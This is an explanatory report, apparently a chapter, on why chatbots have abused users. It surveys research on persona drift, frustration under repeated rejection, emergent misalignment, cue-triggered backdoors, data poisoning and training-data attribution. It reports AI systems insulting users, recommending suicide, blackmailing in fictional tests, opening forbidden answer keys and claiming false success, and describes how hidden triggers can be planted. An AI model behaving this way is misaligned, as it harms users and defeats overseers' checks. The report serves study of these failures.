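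The Yuanbao insults may fit the persona explanation in another way. Asking whether a user can't debug his own code sounds like an impatient senior programmer, and reviewers, evaluators and engineers all lie near the assistant end of the main direction. A bad-tempered code reviewer might therefore be too close to the assistant for a drift measurement to detect the change. Gemini's message, which denounced the user on behalf of the universe, is closer to the theatrical style that appeared when Lu and colleagues steered models far from the assistant. This is guesswork from the wording, since nobody has published activations for either reply.

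### Could the switch happen within one reply?

Gemini went from a neutral answer about attention to wishing the user dead from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues averaged the projection over each reply, which can track slow drift but can hide a sudden change within a reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that normal text has a projection of 10 and hostile text 0. A reply that was hostile throughout, like Gemini's, would average 0 and stand out. A 20-token insult inside a 400-token answer about code would only lower the average to 9.5.

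Measuring the projection at every token would solve this and would also help to separate cause from effect. Once a model has written an insult, the insult is part of its context, so its activations will probably look less assistant-like whatever caused the insult. The most informative measurement is therefore the one just before the first hostile token. If the projection has already dropped by then, the persona changed before the model wrote anything hostile. If it drops only afterwards, an unlucky random choice of token may have started the hostile reply, with the change of persona following.

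Google or Tencent could make this measurement by running the logged conversation through the original model once, without having to reproduce the outburst by sampling. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a hostile reply.

There is some evidence that a persona can change abruptly from one reply to the next. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model replied as a character called "Aura", with or without a cap that kept its replies close to the assistant. The cap barely changed the model's position on the axis while it was reading the user's messages. The persona may therefore not be active between replies, and the paper suggests that the model may recover it from its own earlier replies. If so, each reply is a new chance for the wrong character to appear. But Gemini had 19 polite replies to draw on, which should have favoured the polite character.

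The closest anyone has come to forecasting a switch inside a reply is Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. They average a model's activations over the conversation so far, which gives a vector $C$. They also run sample phrases of desirable and undesirable content through the model to obtain average vectors $B$ and $D$, and then compute

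$$x = C \cdot (D - B).$$

If $x$ is positive, the conversation is already closer to the undesirable phrases, and the method predicts undesirable text from the start of the reply. If $x$ is negative, the method predicts that the reply will start well, then compares $B$ and $D$ to predict whether it will turn bad later or stay good.

The method correctly predicted an immediate or a delayed turn in 19 of 21 cases, across seven models and three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The models did not sample at random, so chance did not cause the turns within their replies. However, these were small models without assistant training, so they had no assistant persona to lose. Johnson and Huo also had to specify the undesirable content in advance. An engineer could specify it with sample insults, but nobody seems to have tested whether the method would then warn of an outburst in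 an ordinary homework chat.

### Is "another persona" an explanation or just a label?

A sceptic can object that the persona explanation fits any reply, because polite replies can be attributed to the assistant and hostile ones to some other character. Used this way, "another persona spoke" only redescribes the outburst, without explaining why the other character appeared in that conversation.

The objection is fair to the idea as it stood in 2022 and 2023. The Assistant Axis improves on it because it allows predictions that could fail. If a change of persona produced the Gemini message, then:

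- the projection should fall before the first hostile token, not only after it;
- capping the activations should make hostile replies rarer when engineers replay the conversation, while a change of the same size in a random direction should not;
- steering the model away from the assistant in ordinary homework chats should produce more insults, and not just more poetry.

Nobody has published any of these tests for an outburst, but similar interventions have had mixed results. Capping worked on persona jailbreaks and in the Llama conversation. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds support from SAE latents, directions in a model's activations that often match recognisable concepts. It identified a set of latents, most of which were nearly inactive when the model answered as the assistant. Steering with them moved the model between the assistant and role-played characters, both in its wording and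 along an axis similar to Lu and colleagues'.

Two other interventions failed. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant after a coding session. Its projection recovered but its manner did not, and its score for sounding like an assistant fell by 0.24 points. They tried only one layer and a few strengths, so a different setting might have worked. *Social Priors* (2026) examined four further-trained versions of the same model. All had moved away from the assistant end, the antisocial version furthest. Capping did not change the effect the study measured in their answers to questions about trust and cooperation. A model can therefore move along the axis and behave differently without the movement causing the behaviour.

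Even a successful capping test would leave the trigger unknown. Suppose the stray text in Reddy's message made the model less certain, an unlikely token then turned the reply against him, and a hostile character took over. Capping might prevent the outburst by blocking the last step, even though the first two had set it off. Engineers would still need a separate replay without the stray text to find out whether it mattered.

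## Does repeated correction provoke hostility?

Both of Yuanbao's insults came after a user had repeatedly asked for changes. People often lose their temper when someone keeps sending their work back, and a model trained on human writing might continue such a conversation in the same way. This would explain an outburst only if repeated rejection led the model to use emotional language and the model then directed that emotion at the user. There is good evidence that rejection leads a few models to use emotional language, but very little that they then attack the user.

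### What rejection did to Gemma

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested nine models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, by giving them tasks and rejecting every answer. Most of the eight test conditions used number puzzles with no solution, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever producing 150. The researchers told the models that this puzzle had a solution. The other conditions used simple questions, such as the capital of France, and ordinary requests from a public collection of real chats. Conversations lasted three to eight turns. Most rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right", but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

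The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative expression in each reply and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme). A mild apology scored 1 or 2, and a score of 5 or more counted as high frustration.

In the eight-turn puzzles, over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's runs scored 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's mean score rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. Its worst replies broke down into capital letters and rows of crying emojis. The Gemini models stayed coherent but apologised abjectly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called its performance "abysmal". On the ordinary requests, no model reached 5 before the third turn.

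### Did the scale measure distress?

*Model Drama*, a blog post drafted with AI help, objects that the scale confuses emphatic disagreement with distress. It cites the highest-scoring replies that other models gave to the ordinary requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a 4 for telling the user that calling the answer incorrect again would not change it. Grok 4.1 got a 6 for telling the user to "drop the pretense". GPT-5.2 got a 5 for an unemotional calculation in which a radius would have to "expand violently".

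The objection is right about these replies. Soligo and colleagues did have a second model rescore 260 replies, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the first judge's. But the second model followed the same instructions, so it could easily have made the same mistakes.

Such mistakes can't account for the main result, though, because they raise the scores of the models that stayed calm, which makes Gemma stand out less. The wording of the replies also supports the judge's scores. The words most typical of Gemma's high-scoring puzzle replies included "struggling", "myself" and "frustrated", while those most typical of OLMo's were nearly all terms such as "denominator".

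The criticism matters more for outbursts, because the scores can't show how often a model was hostile to the user. Grok's demand was aimed at the user, yet it got the same score as a reply in which Gemma said it was "failing spectacularly".

### What makes the frustration grow

Soligo and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time to see what the escalation depended on. These are Gemma's results on the puzzles:

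| Version | Mean frustration | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with rejections | 1.5 rising to 5.5 | Over 70% by turn 8 |
| "Okay" or "Continue" in place of each rejection | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections kept, the model's earlier replies hidden | 1.7 rising to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
| Whole history pasted into one user message | 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% |

Failing at a puzzle for eight turns had little effect on Gemma unless the user kept saying its answers were wrong. Gemma's own earlier replies then amplified the effect (self-conditioning). Hiding those replies removed both the failed attempts and the emotional language, so the test can't show which mattered more.

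In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B and compared the results with matched conversations that contained no rejections. Four rejections of ordinary requests raised the frustration score by 4.25 points on average, and the score rose in all 12 scenarios. Seven rejections on the puzzles raised it by only 2.75, so the effect doesn't require an impossible task. The effect fell to near zero after a single neutral message.

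Rejection changed Gemma's behaviour as well as its tone. Jhaveri and colleagues gave it chances to claim a false success, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral messages, and nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Measurements of frustration and desperation in the model's activations helped predict the misbehaviour, but the judge's frustration score did not. Rejection may therefore affect the model even when its tone stays calm. However, the researchers did not measure whether Gemma insulted the user.

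### Post-training can raise or lower it

To find out where the tendency comes from, Soligo and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. Base models aren't built to chat, so the researchers gave every model the start of a reply and had it write the rest. They took these openings from Gemma's frustrated replies and reworded them to remove Gemma's style.

The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved much alike, but post-training made frustration more common in Gemma and less common in the other two. When continuing a puzzle reply that had a neutral opening, post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base version and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Outsiders can't tell which part of Google's training caused the increase. One reader of the researchers' online summary of *Gemma Needs Help* suggested that Google trains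 its models so hard to please that they can't cope when they fail to.

The tendency was easy to reduce. The researchers took 280 pairs of puzzle replies, one calm and one frustrated, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% on average across conditions, and Gemma's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not drop. Training Gemma to imitate calm replies did not work.

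However, the training that prevented spirals did not teach the model to recover from one. When the researchers started a reply with extremely distressed text, 38% of the retrained model's continuations still scored 5 or more. No model they tried recovered consistently. This resembles Gemini's "But I don't want to" drafts.

### Gemini's spirals in 2025

Users had seen the same behaviour in ordinary work. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports to between June and early August 2025. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* describes a June screenshot in which Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer reported another case, in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug in a user's project. It called itself a disgrace to a growing list of things, then repeated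 "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times in a row, according to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that it affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that updates had already partly addressed it.

Looping explains the 80 repetitions well, but not why the phrase was an insult or why Gemini aimed it at itself. The experiments on Gemma suggest an answer, because Gemma is a related model and starts reproaching itself when a user keeps rejecting its work. But Soligo and colleagues couldn't examine Gemini's training or its base models, so it is only a plausible guess that the two models' behavior has the same cause.

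### From self-reproach to attacking the user

The main gap in this explanation is that the distress is nearly always aimed at the model itself, whereas an outburst is aimed at the user. Soligo and colleagues did not count replies that abused the user. Even if none of Gemma's 4,000 replies did, the true rate under these conditions could be as high as about one in 1,300.

Anger was tested separately in open-ended conversations, where a second AI model spent up to 20 turns trying to provoke the first, for example with personal attacks or by denying what had been said. For anger, the second model was told to get the assistant itself to express anger rather than play an angry character. Among the open models tested this way, the Gemma models scored highest for frustration, fear and depression, but not for anger. A moderate anger score required only clear annoyance, so even a moderate score would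 not have meant abuse.

Gemma showed some internal signs of anger. In one long puzzle conversation, the researchers measured how strongly its middle layers favoured words for six basic emotions. Anger was already elevated by the end of the first turn, and sadness later replaced it. Frustration was not one of the six categories, so words for it may well have counted as anger.

The most detailed work on such patterns studied a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They calculated an "emotion vector" for each emotion by averaging the model's activations for it and subtracting the average over all the emotions. When they sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, anger, hostility and frustration fell into the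 same group. The researchers don't find this surprising, since the words have related meanings, and the grouping doesn't show that frustration leads to hostility.

Steering provides stronger evidence that these vectors affect behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and knew that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that moderate steering toward anger made blackmail more common. Under strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. This is the work's closest result to an outburst, but the researchers had added the anger artificially and the scenario supplied a target. Steering with the "hostile" vector made the model less inclined to choose a task,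 which provides little evidence about insults.

Two other findings help explain what happened with Gemma, if they hold for it too. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors reflect the current passage rather than a lasting mood. Frustration that builds over many turns would then have to persist through the text of the conversation, which fits the weaker effect when Gemma's earlier replies were hidden. Anthropic also reports that post-training made the "gloomy" and "broody" vectors more active in Claude and the "exasperated" one less active. Similar training could make a model direct hostility at itself rather than at the user.

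*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to Anthropic's term "functional emotions", because the vectors don't reorganise attention and motivation as emotions do in animals. That may be a good reason to avoid the term, but the steering results don't depend on what the vectors are called.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) describes an experiment on 25 open models in which self-reproach sometimes turned into abuse. The researchers extracted a pattern of activations from sentences about painful situations, including humiliation and repeated failure. Of 21 kinds of conversation, repeated rejection of the model's work activated this pattern the most strongly after gaslighting. When the researchers added the pattern while the models continued neutral sentences ending in "I feel:", the models mostly wrote that they were worthless failures. Sometimes, especially in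 base models, they switched from "I" to "you", calling the person addressed a liar and wishing them dead.

This suggests that contempt for oneself and contempt for someone else can be close together in a model, so that a small change in wording turns one into the other. But the steering was strong, nobody was chatting with the models, and the "you" could be a speaker addressing themselves. Without steering, a Qwen model that users had insulted, dismissed or gaslit never chose to delete a user's photos in 560 opportunities. Deleting photos is an extreme act, though, and a model that never does it might still be rude.

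Current assistants seem more likely to withdraw than to attack. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put eight models through five-turn conversations in which the user became steadily more abusive. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases. Claude Fable 5 never did, but it stepped back while offering to continue in 42 of 48. When the user was frustrated but made no personal insults, one of 64 conversations ended this way. The rates were similar in English and Chinese. Guey and colleagues did not record whether any model insulted the user in return, so their results can't rule that out.

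### How well does this fit the outbursts?

Bing's "Sydney" is the best example of a chatbot becoming hostile to users who disagreed with it. Another reader of the online summary observed that it was the opposite of Gemma, because it insisted on its own version of the truth over the user's. Perhaps post-training determines whether a model under pressure blames itself or the user, but nobody has tested this on the Bing model.

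The February Yuanbao insult partly fits this pattern, because it came after about five commands and Gemma's responses became frustrated after only a few rejections. But the press reports don't show how the user worded his commands, and asking for a larger font is different from saying that the last attempt was wrong. The reports also mention no apologies or growing frustration before the insult, whereas the distress in Gemma's responses built up over several turns. In the January case, too, the requests to change code may not have included any rejection. Soligo and colleagues' main tests also included neither of the models that could have powered Yuanbao.

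Repeated correction is a poor explanation for Gemini's 2024 message. The student never told Gemini that it was wrong, and most of his requests for rewrites came early in the conversation, so any frustration they caused may have faded, as Gemma's did after one neutral message. The message does resemble the 2025 spirals in style. In both, Gemini repeated variations on a single insulting sentence and widened the insult to the scale of the universe, against the student in 2024 and against itself in 2025. Gemini models may have learned one kind of tirade that they could direct at users or at themselves, but two examples from different versions are thin evidence.

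## Where in training could hostile text come from?

If Gemini models did learn a kind of tirade that they could aim at users or at themselves, they learned it in training. Pre-training text includes a great deal of abuse written by people. Post-training may leave models able to produce similar abuse, and mistakes at that stage can make them more likely to do so.

### Abuse in the pre-training text

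Developers usually filter out only a little of the abuse in training text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the common filters as simple rules that drop pages from certain addresses or with explicit profanity, and notes that harmful examples survive even in collections chosen for their educational value. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, says its developer removed "not safe for work" content and personal data but left filters for individual harms to future models. Gemini's message to the student contained no swear words, so a profanity rule would not have caught similar text.

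Stricter filtering isn't clearly better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. An automatic rater scored the models' continuations of test prompts from 0 to 100, with these results on one of the two test sets:

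| Treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic but easier to detoxify afterwards. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more abuse represents it more distinctly, so later treatment can suppress it with little effect on anything else. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit for steering began to shrink. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to unsafe behaviour even from completely safe data, so perfect filtering would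 not be enough.

The toxicity scores are averages over prompts that often contained abuse or invited it. They don't show which mixture of training data would produce the fewest insults in homework chats, where average toxicity is close to zero and only the rare, highly toxic replies matter.

### Stories about hostile machines

Models also learn from stories in which an AI turns on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pre-training text about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. The study compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in that text, using thousands of scenarios with one harmful and one harmless option. In one scenario, an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

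The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Replacing about 9% of the text to remove most writing about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. Documents about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate on questions that had no matching invented documents, but those about badly behaved AIs made no difference there.

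The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. When a system prompt also asked for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After the same post-training, the model trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, which resembles the 4chan result. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their scenarios concerned deception and power, not insults.

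Anthropic found signs of the same influence in a commercial model, Claude 4, which had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail largely to the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not prepare it to act on its own with software tools. In the unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned about AIs in pre-training, most likely from science fiction. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

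Gemini may also have imitated science fiction, but Claude misbehaved in a setting that its safety training had neglected, while Gemini did so in a homework chat, which is close to what developers train for most. Imitation would not by itself explain why Gemini responded to a quiz question as if it were the start of a dramatic scene.

### Does post-training remove hostility?

One common method of post-training is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, and adjusts the model to reduce

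$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to reply $y$ given prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the original model assigned to it, $\beta$ is a fixed setting, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't require the model to lose the ability to write the rejected reply.

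In 2024 Lee and colleagues studied what this training had changed inside a small model, GPT-2 Medium. They concluded that it mostly turned down a few "toxic neurons", which push the output toward abusive words, but left the model able to produce abuse. If so, anything that turned those neurons up again could bring the abuse back.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO values. If Lee and colleagues were right, this should have produced most of the improvement. In GPT-2 Medium it lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO training lowered it to 0.210, so these neurons accounted for about 24% of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B they accounted for about 3%.

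Most of the improvement came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type. Just over half moved away from toxicity and the rest moved toward it, for a modest net improvement. Lee and colleagues were therefore wrong about how training suppresses toxicity, but they were probably right that it suppresses toxicity rather than removing it, because the vectors through which these neurons affect the output barely changed (the cosine similarity before and after training was 0.99). An unusual context might upset this balance, but Yang and colleagues did not test this, and their models had far less post-training than a commercial chatbot.

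### Emergent misalignment

Post-training can also make a model more hostile. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Although the training examples contained no abuse, the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the examples included an explanation that the insecure code was for teaching. That suggests the model had learned something about the kind of character who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

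Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad advice instead of code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of open-ended questions, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into 2.1 million SAE latents, then narrowed these down:

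1. They measured every latent while the model processed 44 test prompts, before and after training on bad answers.
2. They picked 1,000 latents, guided by how much their activity had increased.
3. They steered the model with each of these latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Adding one of them made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the retrained models behave better.

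The most effective latent, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, activated most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. Steering with it made the model answer like a comically evil villain. Several other latents represented sarcasm, and one represented scathing reviews and was associated with words such as "miserable" and "pathetic". Bad training data seem to have strengthened characters the model had already learned in pre-training.

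The effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the latent almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour in the insecure-code model, but not in a model trained on bad legal information.

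Emergent misalignment in this form doesn't fit the documented outbursts. A chatbot that gave malicious answers to even 1% of ordinary questions would cause thousands of complaints a day, rather than isolated reports. Many of the misaligned answers also recommended something harmful, such as robbing a bank for quick money, without attacking the user. And the effect took a lot of bad data. In Wang and colleagues' training mixtures, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

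### An internal model that insulted users

Wang and colleagues also describe a case much closer to an outburst. For internal tests, OpenAI had trained a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. On the 44 test prompts, 7% of this model's answers were misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were lists of insults that nobody had asked for, or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

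Wang and colleagues think the training to comply had spread beyond the requests it was meant for. A model that had learned to produce insults and suicide advice on request sometimes produced them without being asked. When they trained it further on harmless human-written answers, the share of misaligned replies rose to as much as three times its original level, and the additional replies were mostly of the same kinds.

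This is the best evidence that training alone can lead a model to attack or endanger a user without provocation. But the public never used this model, and it lacked the safety training that public chatbots receive. Public chatbots do learn to write some insults on request, since OpenAI's rules allow users to ask for a roast. This training could spill over in the same way, but much more weakly, and produce an unrequested insult once in many millions of replies. No published measurement confirms this or rules it out.

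### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

A model can also learn to misbehave only in certain contexts. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models on harmful medical advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to answer inside a pair of tags, and every harmful answer appeared inside them. Saxena then asked open-ended questions that had nothing to do with medicine, with and without the instruction about tags:

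| Model | Misaligned answers with the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

The models linked the misbehaviour to the tags even though the training data contained no good answers without tags to contrast with the bad ones. Anyone who tested Qwen without the tags would have thought it safe.

The cue didn't have to match exactly. When Saxena reworded the instruction, Qwen's misaligned answers fell from 21.8% to 10% or 11%, still far above the rate with no cue. In another experiment, the cue was a request to begin with "it looks like a duck". When "quacks" replaced "looks", misaligned answers rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. That increase may be due to chance, because each percentage in this experiment seems to come from only 80 answers. All of them are close to multiples of 1.25%, or one in 80.

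The separation was weaker for harmful financial advice. Qwen gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the cue and 16% without it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment come up in so many contexts that the model can't confine the behaviour to the tags.

An ordinary topic can serve as a cue even if nobody plants one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, some for poisonous fish dishes. Even when a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, and sometimes more, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they misbehaved when a question mentioned fish or the sea. *ContextLift* (2026) reproduces the effect and tests a remedy: adding safety examples that include sentences from the original training contexts. Duplicating the safety examples without those sentences did not help.

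*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four models on well-behaved answers about one subject made them behave worse on a closely related subject. Their behaviour on other subjects mostly stayed the same.

### Could an accidental cue cause an outburst?

These experiments suggest how a normally polite chatbot could have a hidden weakness. If some hostile text in the training data happened to share an odd feature, such as leftover labels from a certain kind of web page, the model could learn to associate that feature with hostility. The developer's tests would probably miss this because they would not include the feature, and the chatbot would behave well until a user accidentally pasted in text that contained it.

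As a made-up example, suppose the cue occurs in one in 10 million conversations and triggers a hostile reply 10% of the time. The chatbot would turn hostile about once in 100 million conversations. A developer who tested it with 100,000 typical conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including the cue.

No documented outburst is known to have happened this way. The stray "Question 16 (1 point)" and "Listen" in Reddy's last message are the obvious candidates for a cue, but they are probably too common to be one. Many students paste quiz pages into chatbots, so if those words alone triggered hostility 10% of the time, other students should have received similar messages. The cue would have to be a rarer combination, perhaps those words plus the topic of abuse, or have a much weaker effect. Grok's case in July 2025 is not an example either, because the lines xAI blamed were plain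 instructions, and there is no evidence that training had turned them into a special cue.

Google could test whether the model had learned the stray text as a trigger by inserting it into unrelated conversations and counting hostile replies. If it had, some of the effect should carry over to the new conversations and survive small changes in wording, as it did in Saxena's experiments. If the hostility appeared only with the rest of Reddy's conversation, the model probably hadn't learned to respond that way to the stray text alone.

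### Reversed rewards

A programming error can also train a model to be as bad as possible. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how this happened at OpenAI while the company was training a model to write text with positive sentiment. The training rewarded text that people liked and penalised the model for straying from natural language. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the training still favoured natural language and the model wrote fluent text that was "maximally bad".

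The incident shows that a software bug can produce fluent hostility if it affects training. The serving bugs of 2024 and 2025 produced garbled text or wrong words instead. But a full reversal changes every reply, so a developer would notice it before release.

A partial reversal would be harder to spot. People who compare replies for training sometimes mark the worse one as better, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call such flipped preferences "ubiquitous". The DPO formula shows what they do. If a share $\varepsilon$ of otherwise identical comparisons have the wrong label, the average loss is lowest when

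$$\beta\,[\,r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\,] = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 1% of the labels wrong, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so the model still strongly favours the better reply. At 50% it is zero, and above 50% it is negative, so the model learns to favour the worse reply. Scattered mistakes therefore only weaken the preference for better replies, but if most of the labels for one rare kind of conversation are wrong, they could reverse that preference there and leave the chatbot polite everywhere else.

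Many developers use a reward model, a separate model that learns from human comparisons and scores the chatbot's replies during training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful comparisons from one subject area were enough to reverse a leading reward model's preferences in seven other areas. A chatbot trained with a reward model altered in this way could learn to behave badly across many subjects. That would again cause frequent misbehaviour rather than a rare outburst, unless later training corrected most of it.

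### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker could try to cause the same kinds of damage on purpose, which is called data poisoning. They could place harmful examples where a developer will collect training data, or submit them through a service that lets customers retrain a model. The attacker can aim for generally bad behaviour or for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers could use wrong answers that look innocuous to get past checks for malicious data. They also note that earlier studies poisoned models with much smaller shares of bad data than they needed in their own mixtures.

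Poisoning is a poor explanation for the known outbursts. A backdoor with a rare trigger is of little use to an attacker unless someone supplies the trigger, and Reddy, Jianghan and the man in Xi'an all seem to have been doing routine work. An attacker who wanted to embarrass Google or Tencent would more likely have chosen a trigger that many users type, or demonstrated the backdoor publicly. No company has reported finding poisoned data behind an outburst, but none has said publicly that it looked for any.

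### Tracing a reply back to its training data

Training-data attribution tries to identify the documents that made a model more likely to behave in a certain way. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how the behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, write it as

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_m).$$

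For an outburst, $\phi$ could be the log-probability of the hostile reply. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta \phi$ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make the reply more likely. The last term describes how the model's error on training example $z_m$ changes with those parameters, and the minus sign is there because training reduces that error. If learning from the example makes the hostile reply more likely, the example gets a positive score. The matrix $H$ accounts for how the rest of the training data constrain the parameters.

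The exact calculation is impossible for a large model because $H$ has an entry for every pair of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers approximate $H$, or leave it out and check whether the two gradients point in similar directions. Either way, they still need a gradient for every training example they want to rank.

Paulo and colleagues ranked, by influence, 5,900 examples of bad career advice that had made an open model misaligned. They checked the ranking by retraining the model without some of the examples. With all the examples, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth lowered this to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. Influence scores from one model worked less well on others, so outsiders couldn't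 expect to explain Gemini's reply accurately by studying an open model.

They retrained the model 12 times for each such test, which is practical with a few thousand examples. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Training one 12 times would take about 240,000 hours, and commercial models are much larger.

The examples that matter may not look hostile. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) found that standard influence functions did poorly at finding harmful training records. A version that scores individual tokens worked better and could run on a smaller model. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored the tokens in flawed medical advice and made the training ignore the highest-scoring ones. This cut emergent misalignment 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens had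 no effect. In Llama, the confident tone of the bad advice seemed to matter more than its medical vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (2026) also used retraining to check its rankings of which examples made models "evil" or sycophantic.

Vetter and colleagues came closest to tracing hostility to pre-training. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the latents behind emergent misalignment. Many were about villains, domination or cruelty, often on blogs and fan pages. But the models' own training data were secret, so the documents came from a public collection. Also, a document that activates a latent did not necessarily help create it. Models trained on these human-written texts became incoherent more often than malicious. When the training data were instead question-and-answer pairs that an AI had written from the same material, models gave misaligned answers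 up to about 10% of the time.

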